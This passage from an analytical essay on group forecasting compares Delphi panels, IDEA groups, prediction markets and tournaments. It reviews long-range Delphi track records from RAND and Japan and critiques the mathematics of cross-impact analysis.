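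Some groups met and agreed on answers. Members of "nominal groups" made private estimates, talked, and then made private estimates again, as in the IDEA protocol. Members of Delphi groups answered in two rounds at separate computers and saw everyone's estimates and comments between rounds. The remaining groups used play money to trade in a prediction market with a market maker. Each group had an hour to answer ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. For one question, they had to estimate the percentage of Americans who were 65 or over in 2000 (it was 12.4%), given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

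| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Questions significantly better or worse than meetings | Reduction in error compared with statistical groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 better, 0 worse | 0.54 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 better, 1 worse | 0.41 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 better, 3 worse | 0.17 |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 | | not measured |

The overall differences among the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only method with a significant gain over statistical groups, but about two thirds of that gain came from one question, on the American share of world motor vehicle production. On the other nine questions, Delphi's average gain was only 0.2 of a percentage point.

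The markets did worse than specialists had expected. Graefe and Armstrong had asked eight specialists for predictions, most of whom were experienced with prediction markets, and none thought that meetings would beat any of the other methods. But the task probably put markets at a disadvantage. Markets are useful when people know different things. In Graefe and Armstrong's example of choosing a site for a shop, one person may know about property costs and another about traffic. Each could move the price without having to persuade anybody. The students in the experiment were all guessing from much the same general knowledge and from the older figure printed in the question, which was also the market's opening price. A plain average already captures most of what such a group knows, and further trading may only add noise.

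A student who did remember something useful could not tell the other traders why the price had moved. The traders were also novices, and they rated the market the hardest method to use. So the experiment is weak evidence about busy markets with experienced traders. It is also weak evidence about expert Delphi panels, for the same reason as Dalkey's almanac experiments.

Graefe also reports that when participants later gave their own final answers, they departed from the group's result more often if it had come from a market, and that these departures reduced accuracy. A market price comes without reasons, so its users have little basis for deciding whether to trust it.

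### Paying traders before the outcome is known

*Long-Term Forecasting with Prediction Markets*, by Graefe and Weinhardt, describes a trial of markets on the kind of long-range question that organisations usually give to a Delphi panel. In 2007 a European Commission project ran a real-time Delphi on the future of the creative industries, with 288 respondents. One of its 36 statements was that more than 20% of all books would be bought in electronic form. Graefe and Weinhardt opened two play-money markets on five of the statements, one with 18 active experts and one with 20 first-year students. Traders could buy contracts on when each statement would come true: up to 2010, 2011–2020, later, or never.

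To avoid waiting until 2020 to reward the winners, the organisers paid out each contract at the probability the Delphi had given it. If the Delphi put 25% on "up to 2010", that contract paid 25. Traders couldn't look up these probabilities, because the Delphi results came out only after the markets had closed. Final prices in both markets correlated at 0.6 with the Delphi's probabilities, and Graefe and Weinhardt concluded that markets "appear to be applicable for long-term forecasting".

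That conclusion doesn't follow, because the best traders won up to €200 for guessing what the Delphi panel would say. A trader who was sure that the panel was wrong would have lost by betting that way. The correlation measures how well outsiders could anticipate the panel's opinion. Students anticipated it as well as experts did, so it can't have been very hard to guess. (The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 likewise rewarded people for predicting each other's answers on questions whose outcomes wouldn't be known in time.) Two of the four periods have since ended, so anyone could now score both the Delphi and the markets against events, though five statements would be a very small test.

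### Will the finding replicate?

Forecasts of whether published research will hold up allow a fairer comparison. Forecasters bring different knowledge to these questions, and their forecasts can be checked when another team repeats the study with new data. A finding usually counts as replicated if the new result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences, about half of which replicated. If a price of 50% or more counts as predicting that a finding will replicate, the markets were right on 73% of the findings. A simple average of the same people's earlier survey answers was right on 66%. But because the traders had already answered the survey, the market also gave them a second look at each question, which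 is known to improve estimates by itself.

The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, used the IDEA protocol for the same task. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, report that five groups of five people were right on 84% of 25 claims. This isn't directly comparable with the markets' 73%, because the claims were different. The replication results were also already public, and Fraser and colleagues expected that some participants knew some of them, so 84% is probably too high. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that people who considered a broader range of reasons made more accurate judgements. An organiser can see that range in the groups' written answers, but not in a market price.

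Two later projects compared IDEA groups and markets on the same claims. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) checked forecasts against 29 adequate replications.

| Forecast | Share of claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| IDEA groups, experienced members | 69% before discussion, 64% after |
| IDEA groups, beginners | 59% before discussion, 66% after |
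| Prediction market, final price | 69% |
| Survey average | 72% |
| Survey, five top-ranked forecasters | 76% |
| Rule based on the original study's p-value | 76% |
| "Yes" to every claim | 66% |

Each of the 29 claims accounts for about 3.4 percentage points, so most of these gaps amount to one or two claims. The IDEA groups and the market also had different participants. Still, always answering "yes", one of the two simple rules in the table, would have done as well as the IDEA groups did after discussion, because 19 of the 29 claims replicated. The other rule, a formula based only on the strength of the original statistical result, did as well as the best human forecasts.

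The larger comparison comes from a DARPA programme in which repliCATS and a team called Replication Markets both assessed 3,000 papers. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked the forecasts against 37 replications. The markets' median accuracy was 73% and that of repliCATS was 68%, a gap of about two claims. On a measure that ignores the 50% cut-off, the two tied at 0.76. (This is the chance that a finding that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that didn't; guessing scores 0.5.)

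The Center for Open Science's announcement, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), instead gives 76% and 78%, the best figures for the two teams. These probably overstate how well the teams forecast, because repliCATS alone calculated its group forecasts in 38 ways (*repliCATS-SCORE*), and with that many attempts one will do well by luck.

Neither method is clearly ahead on these questions, though with samples of 29 and 37, a real difference of ten points could go undetected. Markets and surveys also seem to produce similar forecasts. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, prices and average survey answers for 41 claims had a correlation of 0.90. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found weaker results for both methods in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication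 outcomes*. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for prices and 0.26 for survey averages, and the survey figure was compatible with no relationship.

### Where the accuracy comes from

If the methods perform about equally, something else must explain why some group forecasts are much better than others. The best evidence comes from the IARPA competition, because the Good Judgment Project varied the features separately. Its papers use Brier's original scale, so the scores below are half the published ones.

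Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, studied 535 volunteers who traded on 113 geopolitical questions. Traders had to state a probability before each order went through, so the researchers could compare prices with stated beliefs from the same people. Prices scored 0.114, where lower is better. A plain average of the stated beliefs was clearly worse, at 0.142. Keeping only the most recent fifth of the beliefs improved this to 0.125, weighting people by past accuracy improved it to 0.109, and pushing the average away from 50% improved it to 0.105.

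The final score is slightly better than the market's, but the difference could be chance. Averaging prices with the stated beliefs beat prices alone by more than chance would explain, so the traders knew things that their trading had not put into the price. Nearly all the improvement over the plain average came from dropping stale answers and giving more weight to traders with better records, and Delphi organisers could do both. However, the traders could see the current price when they stated their beliefs and may have borrowed from it, so the study doesn't show that the beliefs would have been as good without a market.

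Atanasov and colleagues compared ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, in both markets and tournament teams, on 136 questions from the competition's last year. About 400 ordinary forecasters had an error score of 0.108 in a market, and a similar number scored 0.102 in teams. Superforecasters, with fewer than 140 in each condition, scored 0.087 in a market and 0.078 in teams. Using superforecasters cut the error by about 21%, while the difference between markets and tournaments was not statistically significant. A plain average of the superforecasters' answers (0.083) beat the elaborately weighted forecast of the larger crowd, as did random pairs of superforecaster teams with only 24 to 28 people per pair.

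Selection therefore mattered more than aggregation, and aggregation mattered more than the choice between a market and a tournament. Interaction can't explain the superforecasters' advantage, because those in the market traded alone and still had an error 20% lower than ordinary traders. But the advantage may not come from selection alone, since superforecasters also had at least a season's practice and invitations to workshops. The study can't show what formal training adds, because all the forecasters had taken the same online modules, which lasted about an hour.

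Delphi organisers usually choose panellists for their credentials. Atanasov and colleagues, who include Philip Tetlock, cite his earlier finding that education, professional experience and eminence had surprisingly little to do with forecasting accuracy. An organiser could test candidates on short-range questions and invite the best, which might well help more than another round of feedback. One season's results would not be enough, because an ordinary forecaster's rank in one tournament season had a correlation of only 0.38 with their rank in the next, and the correlation for market earnings was 0.20.

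### Decades and disasters

Half of the questions in the IARPA competition lasted less than 82 days. Even over such short periods, order-book markets performed poorly when few people were trading. In a randomised comparison on 147 questions, they scored worse than markets with an automatic market maker (0.123 against 0.106). They did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, and the gap was widest soon after a question opened. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that traders prefer to put their attention and play money into questions that will pay out soon.

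The problem should be worse with real money, which could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens within 20 years, its price is 10 cents, and a trader is confident that the true probability is 2%. Betting against the event costs 90 cents and returns 98 cents on average, a gain of 9%, or about 0.4% a year over 20 years. A savings account would normally pay more, so the trader doesn't bet and the price stays too high. If the contract settled within a month, 9% would be an excellent return and traders would soon correct the price. A market operator can reduce the problem by paying interest on stakes, but traders must still be willing to wait.

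There is little evidence on how accurately prediction market prices forecast events decades away. Graefe describes the Foresight Exchange, a play-money market that opened in 1994 for events in the far future. Researchers found that its prices matched outcomes well on 161 questions, but they used prices from thirty days before each answer was known. In 2009 the same market gave a 20% chance that a private tourist would land on the Moon by the start of 2025. None did, which is consistent with a 20% forecast, but it took more than fifteen years to learn the outcome of that one question.

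Catastrophes cause a different difficulty, because a bet is only worth winning if the winner can spend the money. Let *p* be a trader's probability for the catastrophe, and suppose that a dollar would be worth *v* times as much to the trader after it as without it. Buying "yes" and buying "no" are then equally attractive at a price of

pv / (pv + 1 − p)

If *v* is 1, the price equals the probability. Human extinction makes *v* zero, so the price should be zero whatever traders believe. A disaster that left survivors but destroyed the banks might make *v* 0.1, and a trader who thought it 10% likely would pay about 1%. After milder disasters people may need money more than usual, which is why they buy insurance. If *v* is 2, a trader with the same 10% belief would pay about 18%. An observer who doesn't know *v* can't recover the probability from the price, however many people trade.

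Tournaments have a similar weakness, since no one would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true. A Delphi panel can give an answer undistorted by expected winnings, but its members also lose nothing by being careless. The organisers can't weight members' answers by their track record on such events, because nobody has one.

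## What happened to long-range Delphi forecasts once their dates had passed?

Most of the evidence comes from a 1964 RAND study and Japan's national surveys. Many of the developments these panels expected eventually happened, at least in part. The dates were much less reliable, and the RAND panels expected several radical inventions decades too soon. Nobody has shown that such panels beat a simpler method on a broad set of long-range questions, and the best-known attempt to compare methods is too flawed to show whether they do.

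### RAND's forecasts of 1964

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, just over half of whom worked for RAND or advised it. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel was sent four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people per panel completed each one. For most developments, panel members gave the year by which they thought the development had a 50% chance of having happened, and the panel's date is the median of those years.

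| Development | Median date | Middle half of the answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People land on the Moon and return | 1968–1970 | | 1969 |
| Birth control by pill or other simple, cheap means | 1970 | 1970–1983 | In use by 1970 |
| Machine translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | | Rough translations in the 1970s, mostly grammatical ones in the 2010s |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power plant by 2000, or for at least twenty years afterwards |
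| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | No general system could take such tests until the 2020s |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First lasting successes around 2000 |

(Gordon and Helmer listed developments in the order of their medians, so the ranges for the Moon landing and translation come from the dates of their neighbours in the list.)

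The Moon landing forecast was excellent but probably easy to make. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel's answers for the next 15 years were very close together, and attributed this to the space programme's firm timetable. The panel did badly beyond those 15 years, expecting a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000.

The IQ item is the closest thing in the study to a forecast of general machine intelligence, and it was unusually clearly defined. An earlier wording asked about machines as the most significant intelligence on Earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced it with the IQ test. They later added that "comprehending" the test meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1995 and then to 1990.

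The automation panel's forecast looked 26 years ahead and was wrong by more than 30 years. The panel gave only even odds for 1990, but that doesn't fully excuse the error. Three of the panels, including this one, also named years by which they were 90% confident, typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% years. If that ratio held for the IQ item, the panel was 90% confident of such a machine by about 2011.

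Most items had no such definition. Gordon and Helmer conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for a development that was bound to be gradual. Such ambiguity makes it easy to judge the forecasts generously afterwards. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), RAND's own retrospective, mentions automated translators, artificial organs and oral contraception among the study's successes. The translators arrived about forty years later than forecast, if "correct grammar" has its normal meaning.

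The population forecasts are easier to check because they are numbers. The panel's median forecast for 1984 was 4.3 billion people, and the actual figure was about 4.8 billion. Its median for 2000 was 5.1 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Its median for 2100 was about 8 billion, which the world passed in 2022.

Gordon and Helmer also plotted a continuation of past population growth, and the middle half of the panel's answers lay below it. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, gives 4.7 billion for 1984 and 6.4 billion for 2000, much closer to the actual figures than the panel's forecasts. The same rate gives 47 billion for 2100, which nobody expects. The panel was right that growth would slow, but expected the slowdown too early.

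In January 1964, the war panel's median estimate was a 10% probability of another major war within ten years, and either 20% or 25% within 25 years (Gordon and Helmer give both figures). No such war came, but a single outcome is very little evidence of the panel's accuracy. The estimates also weren't very stable. Among people who had also answered in June 1963, nobody had raised their ten-year figure by January, and the median reduction was a fifth. Gordon and Helmer thought events in those seven months had made the panel more hopeful.

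### Japan's surveys

Japan has repeated its Delphi survey about every five years, giving it by far the longest record. The first five surveys, from 1971 to 1992, contained 4,320 topics. For the ninth survey, expert panels classed each of these topics as fully, partially or not realised by the end of 2009. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that around 70% had been at least partially realised.

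NISTEP, the institute that runs the surveys, did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because the actual years were often too hard to determine. The 70% figure therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the forecasts. A development that the panel expected in 1985 and that arrived in 2008 counts towards the 70%. A topic forecast for 2018 counts against it if nothing had happened by 2009, although the panel might still have turned out to be right.

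The 70% hardly depends on the Delphi, because whether a topic has come about has nothing to do with the date respondents gave it. The figure would have been the same if they had all answered at random. It measures the organisers' skill at choosing plausible topics and isn't evidence that several rounds of expert judgement produce good dates.

"Partially realised" is also a broad category. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey that came about more than five years early, all of which the judges had rated as only partially realised. They include explaining how individuals age and using the knowledge in anti-ageing therapy, AI that imitates the brain's thought process, and human efforts that help to balance the Earth's heat budget. Saying that any of these had happened by 2009, even in part, seems generous. The judges sat on panels organised for the institute's own new survey, and a check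 by outsiders might well have given a lower figure.

Some evidence about timing survives because the surveys often asked about the same development again. Successive panels gave the following dates for a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body.

| Survey | Predicted year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
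| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |
| 2009 | 2023 | 14 |

For more than thirty years, the surveys' forecasts put the solution 14 to 21 years away. Three of the surveys have two dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science. Those two dates were never more than four years apart, so the two fields' forecasts were much closer to each other than to what happened. The forecast date for an integrated traffic-control system for large cities also moved back, from 1983 in the 1971 survey to 2003 in the 1992 survey, which described the system a little differently.

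Any correction for experts' optimism, such as adding ten years to their dates, would have to vary by field, because the experts in life science erred towards pessimism. The fifth survey gave dates after 2010 to 46 life-science topics, and the judges found that 29 of them had come about, at least in part, by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo suspects that experts in the life sciences had become used to assuming that everything takes a long time. The judges' generosity probably explains some of the difference too.

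Animal cloning is the best-known case of a development that came earlier than forecast. In the sixth survey, the median forecast for when livestock could be cloned from a body cell was 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after respondents had filled in the questionnaire. The 1971 survey was much closer, with a date of 2000 for cloning laboratory animals from body cells.

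Yokoo blames the use of the median, which can hide a minority that sees a breakthrough coming. If 30% of respondents had said 1998 and the rest had said 2010 or later, the median would be 2010 or later, and only the lower quartile would show the disagreement. If the minority were 20%, the quartile wouldn't show it either. Yokoo does not report how many people expected cloning soon, so we know that the median was wrong but not that a minority was right. The respondents who anticipated a breakthrough in superconductors shortly before 1986 are better evidence that a minority can be right. Gordon and Helmer had seen the problem in their own study and regretted not pressing harder for the reasons behind minority opinions.

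About 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys failed because another technology did the job instead. In 1992, for example, experts expected an international ISDN network (a digital telephone system) to cover almost every country by 2004, but the internet took its place. Topics that described only a service could still come true if the technology changed. Experts in the 1971 survey expected worldwide booking of transport and hotels by 1980 and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987, and both came about, though not necessarily on time. Yokoo's examples don't amount to a test, but they suggest that organisers should ask when people will be able to do something without specifying how.

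### Did other methods do better?

Follow-ups of single Delphi panels usually cover too few forecasts to measure accuracy precisely. Finley and Parenté (2019) revisited 31 scenarios that 50 professionals had judged 30 years earlier. With only 31 scenarios, chance alone can easily shift the share of correct forecasts by up to 18 percentage points in either direction.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) was a larger study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Mullins's team collected 761 usable forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents. They could determine the outcomes of 435, and kept 423 for the statistical tests after removing outliers. A forecast was a hit if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon in either direction. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, was a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.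 Mullins calculated that a random guess would be a hit 21% of the time.

| Method | Forecasts | Events that had happened | Hits | Hit rate | Hit rate among events that had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 52 | 38 | 49% | 73% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 25 | 15 | 42% | 60% |
| Models | 107 | 63 | 41 | 38% | 65% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 64 | 40 | 31% | 63% |
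| Expert opinion | 58 | 19 | 10 | 17% | 53% |

(The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. The last column follows from the others and is not in Mullins's report.)

Mullins concludes that every method beat a random guess and that trend analysis beat expert opinion. But expert opinion had a hit rate of 17%, below the 21% for guessing. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, found that expert opinion was not, and wrongly inferred that it was better.

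Gordon and Helmer's 1964 Delphi study supplied 60 of the 61 "expert opinion" forecasts that the team started with. The comparison's evidence on Delphi therefore comes from a single study, in which the same few panels made all the forecasts.

How high should a good panel have scored? A 50% date isn't a promise that the event will happen close to that date. Take the ratio of 1.8 between the panels' 90% and 50% dates, and suppose that the possible dates of an event follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of the curve is then

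ln 1.8 / 1.28 ≈ 0.46

and the chance that the event happens between 0.7 and 1.3 times the median horizon is about 50%. So even a perfectly calibrated panel would have had a hit rate of only about 50%. By that standard 17% is still poor.

Some of the shortfall comes from the scoring, though. Gordon and Helmer summarized their results in sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000, which included things the panels expected well before those years. Mullins's team treated such statements as forecasts that something would *first* appear in about 1984 or 2000. Birth control, for example, had a median date of 1970 but appears in the 1984 sketch, so under this rule it would count as a miss if it arrived exactly when the panel expected.

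The sketch for 1984 also mentions "light-weight rocket-type personnel armament". Mullins's team took this to be the bazooka, which dates from 1942, but the weapons panel had described a cheap weapon that fired silent plastic projectiles. The team recorded a 42-year error, then dropped the item as an outlier.

The gap between the methods is also smaller among events that had happened. The Delphi panels' hit rate rises to 53%, against 73% for quantitative trends, and with only 19 Delphi forecasts left, the difference could be chance. Both rates are far above the 21% for Mullins's random guess, which is a fairer comparison here because it assumes that the event happens within 59 years. The panels' dates therefore seem to have contained some information. Their main failing was that two thirds of the developments had not happened.

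This probably reflects the questions as much as the method. About half of the quantitative trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural populations. A growing city will usually reach a forecast population eventually, but people may never build a Moon base, and in 1964 there was no trend to extrapolate for one. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same questions. RAND's population forecasts allow this on a very small scale, and trend extrapolation did better on them up to 2000.

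Leaving out events that never happened also undermines Mullins's finding that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins could calculate an error in years for only 236 of the 423 forecasts. Many of the excluded forecasts were too early, because the developments they predicted still hadn't arrived.

An earlier study by the same firm, published by Fye and colleagues in 2013, covered about 300 technology forecasts and also found that quantitative methods were the most accurate. Forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones. Mullins found no further decline beyond ten years, with hit rates of 34% at ten years and 37% at more than twenty, but each of those groups mixes different subjects and methods.

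In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. One of his examples is a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but Mullins counted the forecast as a miss because the figure had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser also finds the random-guess comparisons in both studies unconvincing.

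His search for other track records found only a few systematic studies, including one by Parenté and Anderson-Parenté (2011), and all had many of the same weaknesses. The forecasters had often been vague, had rarely said how confident they were, and had little reason to expect anyone would check. In most cases, nobody had made a simple forecast at the time that theirs could be compared with.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), which was not a Delphi study, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener gave some idea of their confidence. They listed 100 innovations that somebody responsible considered very likely before 2000, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. According to Open Philanthropy, about 45% came true. This looks like great overconfidence, although many of the items were hard to judge. The 45% also has no baseline, because nobody asked other informed people in 1967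 how obvious the innovations seemed.

### How quickly does accuracy fade?

Better evidence exists for shorter periods. In a study Philip Tetlock published in 2005, experts gave probabilities for clearly defined outcomes, such as whether a governing party would lose, keep or strengthen its majority. In the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces, the experts' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points on forecasts of one or two years and about 16 points on longer ones, mostly of three to five years. The experts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes on the shorter forecasts and about 13% on the longer ones.

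That is a small decline, but from a low starting point. Expertise didn't help much. On the longer forecasts, people answering questions outside their field predicted the same share of the variation as specialists did, and were slightly better calibrated. This fits Tetlock's finding that credentials are only weakly related to accuracy. Expertise could matter more in technology forecasts, since specialists may know about work in progress that outsiders don't.

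The Good Judgment Project's data from the IARPA competition cover little more than a year but separate forecasters by skill. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at telling which outcome was more likely. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer periods. He may be right, but the competition asked about near-term events, and accuracy that holds steady between four months and a year could still drop sharply before year ten.

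## How does cross-impact analysis calculate probabilities, and have the results been tested?

Cross-impact analysis adjusts the probabilities that experts initially supply, but there is very little evidence on whether the adjusted probabilities are more accurate. Some versions also shift the probabilities for reasons unrelated to what the experts know.

Cross-impact analysis does address a real problem, because a list of separate dates can't show how the forecast events depend on each other. The Moon base and the Mars flights that RAND's space panel forecast in 1964 all depended on space budgets staying high after the first Moon landing, so they were likely to succeed or fail together.

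### How the simulation works

Gordon and Hayward published the first computer version of cross-impact analysis in 1968. *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (Schindler, 1979) describes how it worked. Gordon and Hayward listed events and gave each one an initial probability and a likely date. For every pair, they judged whether the first event would make the second more or less likely, and how strongly. The program then went through the list, starting with any events that had to come before others, and drew a random number to decide whether each event happened. It adjusted the probabilities of the events it had not yet decided only if the event happened. The program repeated this process 1,000 times, so an event that happened in 430 runs received an adjusted probability of 43%.

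Their rule for the adjustment amounts to

P′ = P + kS × (t − m)/t × P(1 − P)

where *P* is the current probability of the affected event, *k* is +1 if the earlier event helps it and −1 if it hinders it, and *S* is the strength of the effect, from 0 to 1. The fraction gives more weight to events that happen early: *t* is how far ahead the forecast looks, and *m* is when the earlier event happens.

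Gordon and Hayward chose this rule partly for convenience and suggested that others try different ones. Its main defect is that P(1 − P) is tiny for unlikely events. The strongest possible effect can raise a 50% event to 75%, but it can't raise a 1% event above 2%. The rule therefore can't represent many of the cases a planner would care about, such as a war that is very unlikely this year but quite likely if a certain government falls.

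Selwyn Enzer, who also worked on the early method, therefore switched to odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In Gordon's example, an event has a probability of 25%, or odds of 0.33. If experts think another event would raise the probability to 60%, the odds become 1.5, which is 4.5 times as high. When that other event happens in a run, the program multiplies the first event's current odds by 4.5. A multiplier of 20 raises a 20% event to 83%, whereas the 1968 rule could raise it to 36% at most.

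With ten events, the experts must supply 10 initial probabilities and 90 conditional ones. With 40 events, which is at the upper end of normal practice, they must supply 1,560 conditional probabilities, and Gordon warns that the chances of "falling asleep before completion are high". Sackman spent 19 seconds on each question in the Bell Canada Delphi, and at that pace the 1,560 judgements would take more than eight hours.

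The simulation also adds some noise. With 1,000 runs, chance typically moves a 30% result by about 1.5 percentage points, so a change of a point or two may be noise. More runs reduce the noise but don't correct bad judgements.

### Answers that can't all be true

Experts can easily give probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose they say that event A has a 50% chance, that event B has a 30% chance, and that B would have an 80% chance if A happened. Then A and B would happen together 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. But B happens only 30% of the time in total. To make the figures add up, the probability of B without A would have to be

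(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = −0.2

which is impossible. In general, the answer has to satisfy

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A) ≤ P(B given A) ≤ P(B) / P(A)

as well as lying between 0 and 1. In this example, it can't be higher than 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

When an answer falls outside the limits, Gordon would have the experts decide which of their judgements to change. They may have set the initial probability of B too low or exaggerated the effect of A, and they may learn something by finding out which. Enzer's program instead moved the answer to the nearest possible value, so 80% would become 60%. If B has a 60% chance when A happens, those cases account for all of B's 30% probability, so the adjusted figures imply that B can never happen without A, which no expert had said.

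Keeping each answer within its limits isn't enough, either. The probability that A and B both happen must be the same whichever event one starts from:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

An example by Gordon breaks this rule. It has four events and twelve conditional probabilities, all within their limits. Event 1 has a probability of 25%, and event 2 has a 50% chance if event 1 happens, so the probability of both is 12.5%. But event 2 has a probability of 40%, and event 1 has a 60% chance if event 2 happens, which puts the probability of both at 24%. The other five pairs are inconsistent too. As Jackson and Lawton pointed out in 1976, half of the matrix follows from the other half, so experts who fill in every cell have many chances to contradict themselves.

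Gordon's illustration about the chemical industry suggests why this happens. Chemists might start doing much of their research on computers (25% likely), and conventional research might start to bring declining returns (20%). The probability of declining returns falls to 5% if research moves to computers, and the probability of that move rises to 50% if returns decline. Both judgements make sense as claims about causes, since computers could make research more productive and poor returns could push companies towards computers. But they are inconsistent as conditional probabilities, which describe how often two events occur together, not which one caused the other. The first judgement implies that both events would happen 1.25% of the time, and the second implies 10%.

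People who fill in these matrices seem to have the same difficulty. Mitchell and Tydeman, whose work Schindler reviews, reported that participants were often confused by the questions and tended to read them as "if A happens first, how likely is B?" They proposed asking that question directly and calculating the ordinary conditional probabilities from the answers. In 1972, Murray Turoff had assumed that people would be consistent by their own standards if they could see at a terminal what their estimates implied and revise them until the model behaved as they expected. Schindler doubted that anyone could quantify a complex problem so well on demand. Turoff's procedure is also biased, because people who stop revising when the results look right will mostly get back the opinions they started with.

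### Counting the same influence twice

Before experts can give an initial probability for B, they need to know whether to allow for the possibility of A. In one practice Gordon describes, experts judge each event as if the others had not happened, and the simulation adds the effects. In the other, which Gordon calls more elegant, experts take the other events into account from the start. If experts do the second but the program assumes the first, the program adds effects that the experts have already included.

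Take the same two events, with A at 50% and B at 30%, where the 30% already allows for A. Suppose A would triple the odds of B. The odds rise from 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 to 1.29, which is a probability of 56.25%. If the program decides A first and changes nothing when A fails, as in 1968, the adjusted probability of B is

0.5 × 0.5625 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.43

The forecast rose from 30% to 43% only because the program counted again the chance that A would help B, which the experts had already included in their estimate. The 13-point increase is therefore not a discovery about how the events interact.

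To avoid this, the program has to lower the probability of B when A fails. The right figure is the one that brings the average back to 30%:

(0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5625) / 0.5 = 0.0375

So if the odds of B triple when A happens, they must be divided by 11 when A doesn't happen. Many experts would be surprised to learn that their estimates implied this and may well want to revise them, which is a good reason to show them the figure. Enzer later added an adjustment for events that don't happen, and Gordon's 1994 version calculates it this way.

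With that correction, the two-event simulation returns the probabilities that the experts gave it. Gordon accepts that larger matrices behave similarly. If the initial probabilities already allow for the other events, the adjusted ones should be similar, and any differences come from inconsistent judgements or from combinations of three or more events that the experts never considered. Experts who judge well therefore learn almost nothing new from the adjusted probabilities, and the value of the exercise has to come from asking what would change if some event were certain.

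The what-if results are also inconsistent with the conditional probabilities. In the chemical illustration, the chance of declining returns is initially 20%, rising to 40% if the government intervenes more in innovation, but the rerun that treats the intervention as certain gives only 29%. This is probably because the program draws events in random order. In about half the runs, it decides whether returns decline before it reaches the intervention, so it uses the initial 20%. In the other half it uses 40%, and the average is 30%. All eight such results that Gordon reports, four for each of two assumed events, are within about a percentage point of the midpoint between the initial and conditional probabilities.

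This can be defended on the grounds that an intervention that could come at any time before the forecast date will sometimes come too late to have any effect. But then the experts need to know that the question is about an intervention that comes first. If they took it to mean an intervention at any time, they have already allowed for the late ones, so the 40% they gave is already the answer to the what-if question, and the simulation dilutes it.

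### A hundred numbers for 1,023 unknowns

Ten events that may or may not happen can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A complete forecast gives each combination a probability, and 1,023 of these are independent because they must all add up to 100%. The experts supply 100 probabilities. If these are consistent, only 55 are independent, because half of the conditional probabilities can be calculated from the rest.

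The missing numbers can matter a great deal. Suppose that three events each have a 50% chance, and that knowing about any one of them tells you nothing about any other. If they are fully independent, all three happen together one time in eight. But if the third happens only when exactly one of the first two does, all three never happen together. If it instead happens whenever the first two both happen or both fail, all three happen together a quarter of the time. The experts' judgements about single events and pairs would be identical in all three cases. If the planner is worried about a disaster that requires all three events, the matrix can only narrow its probability to between 0 and 25%.

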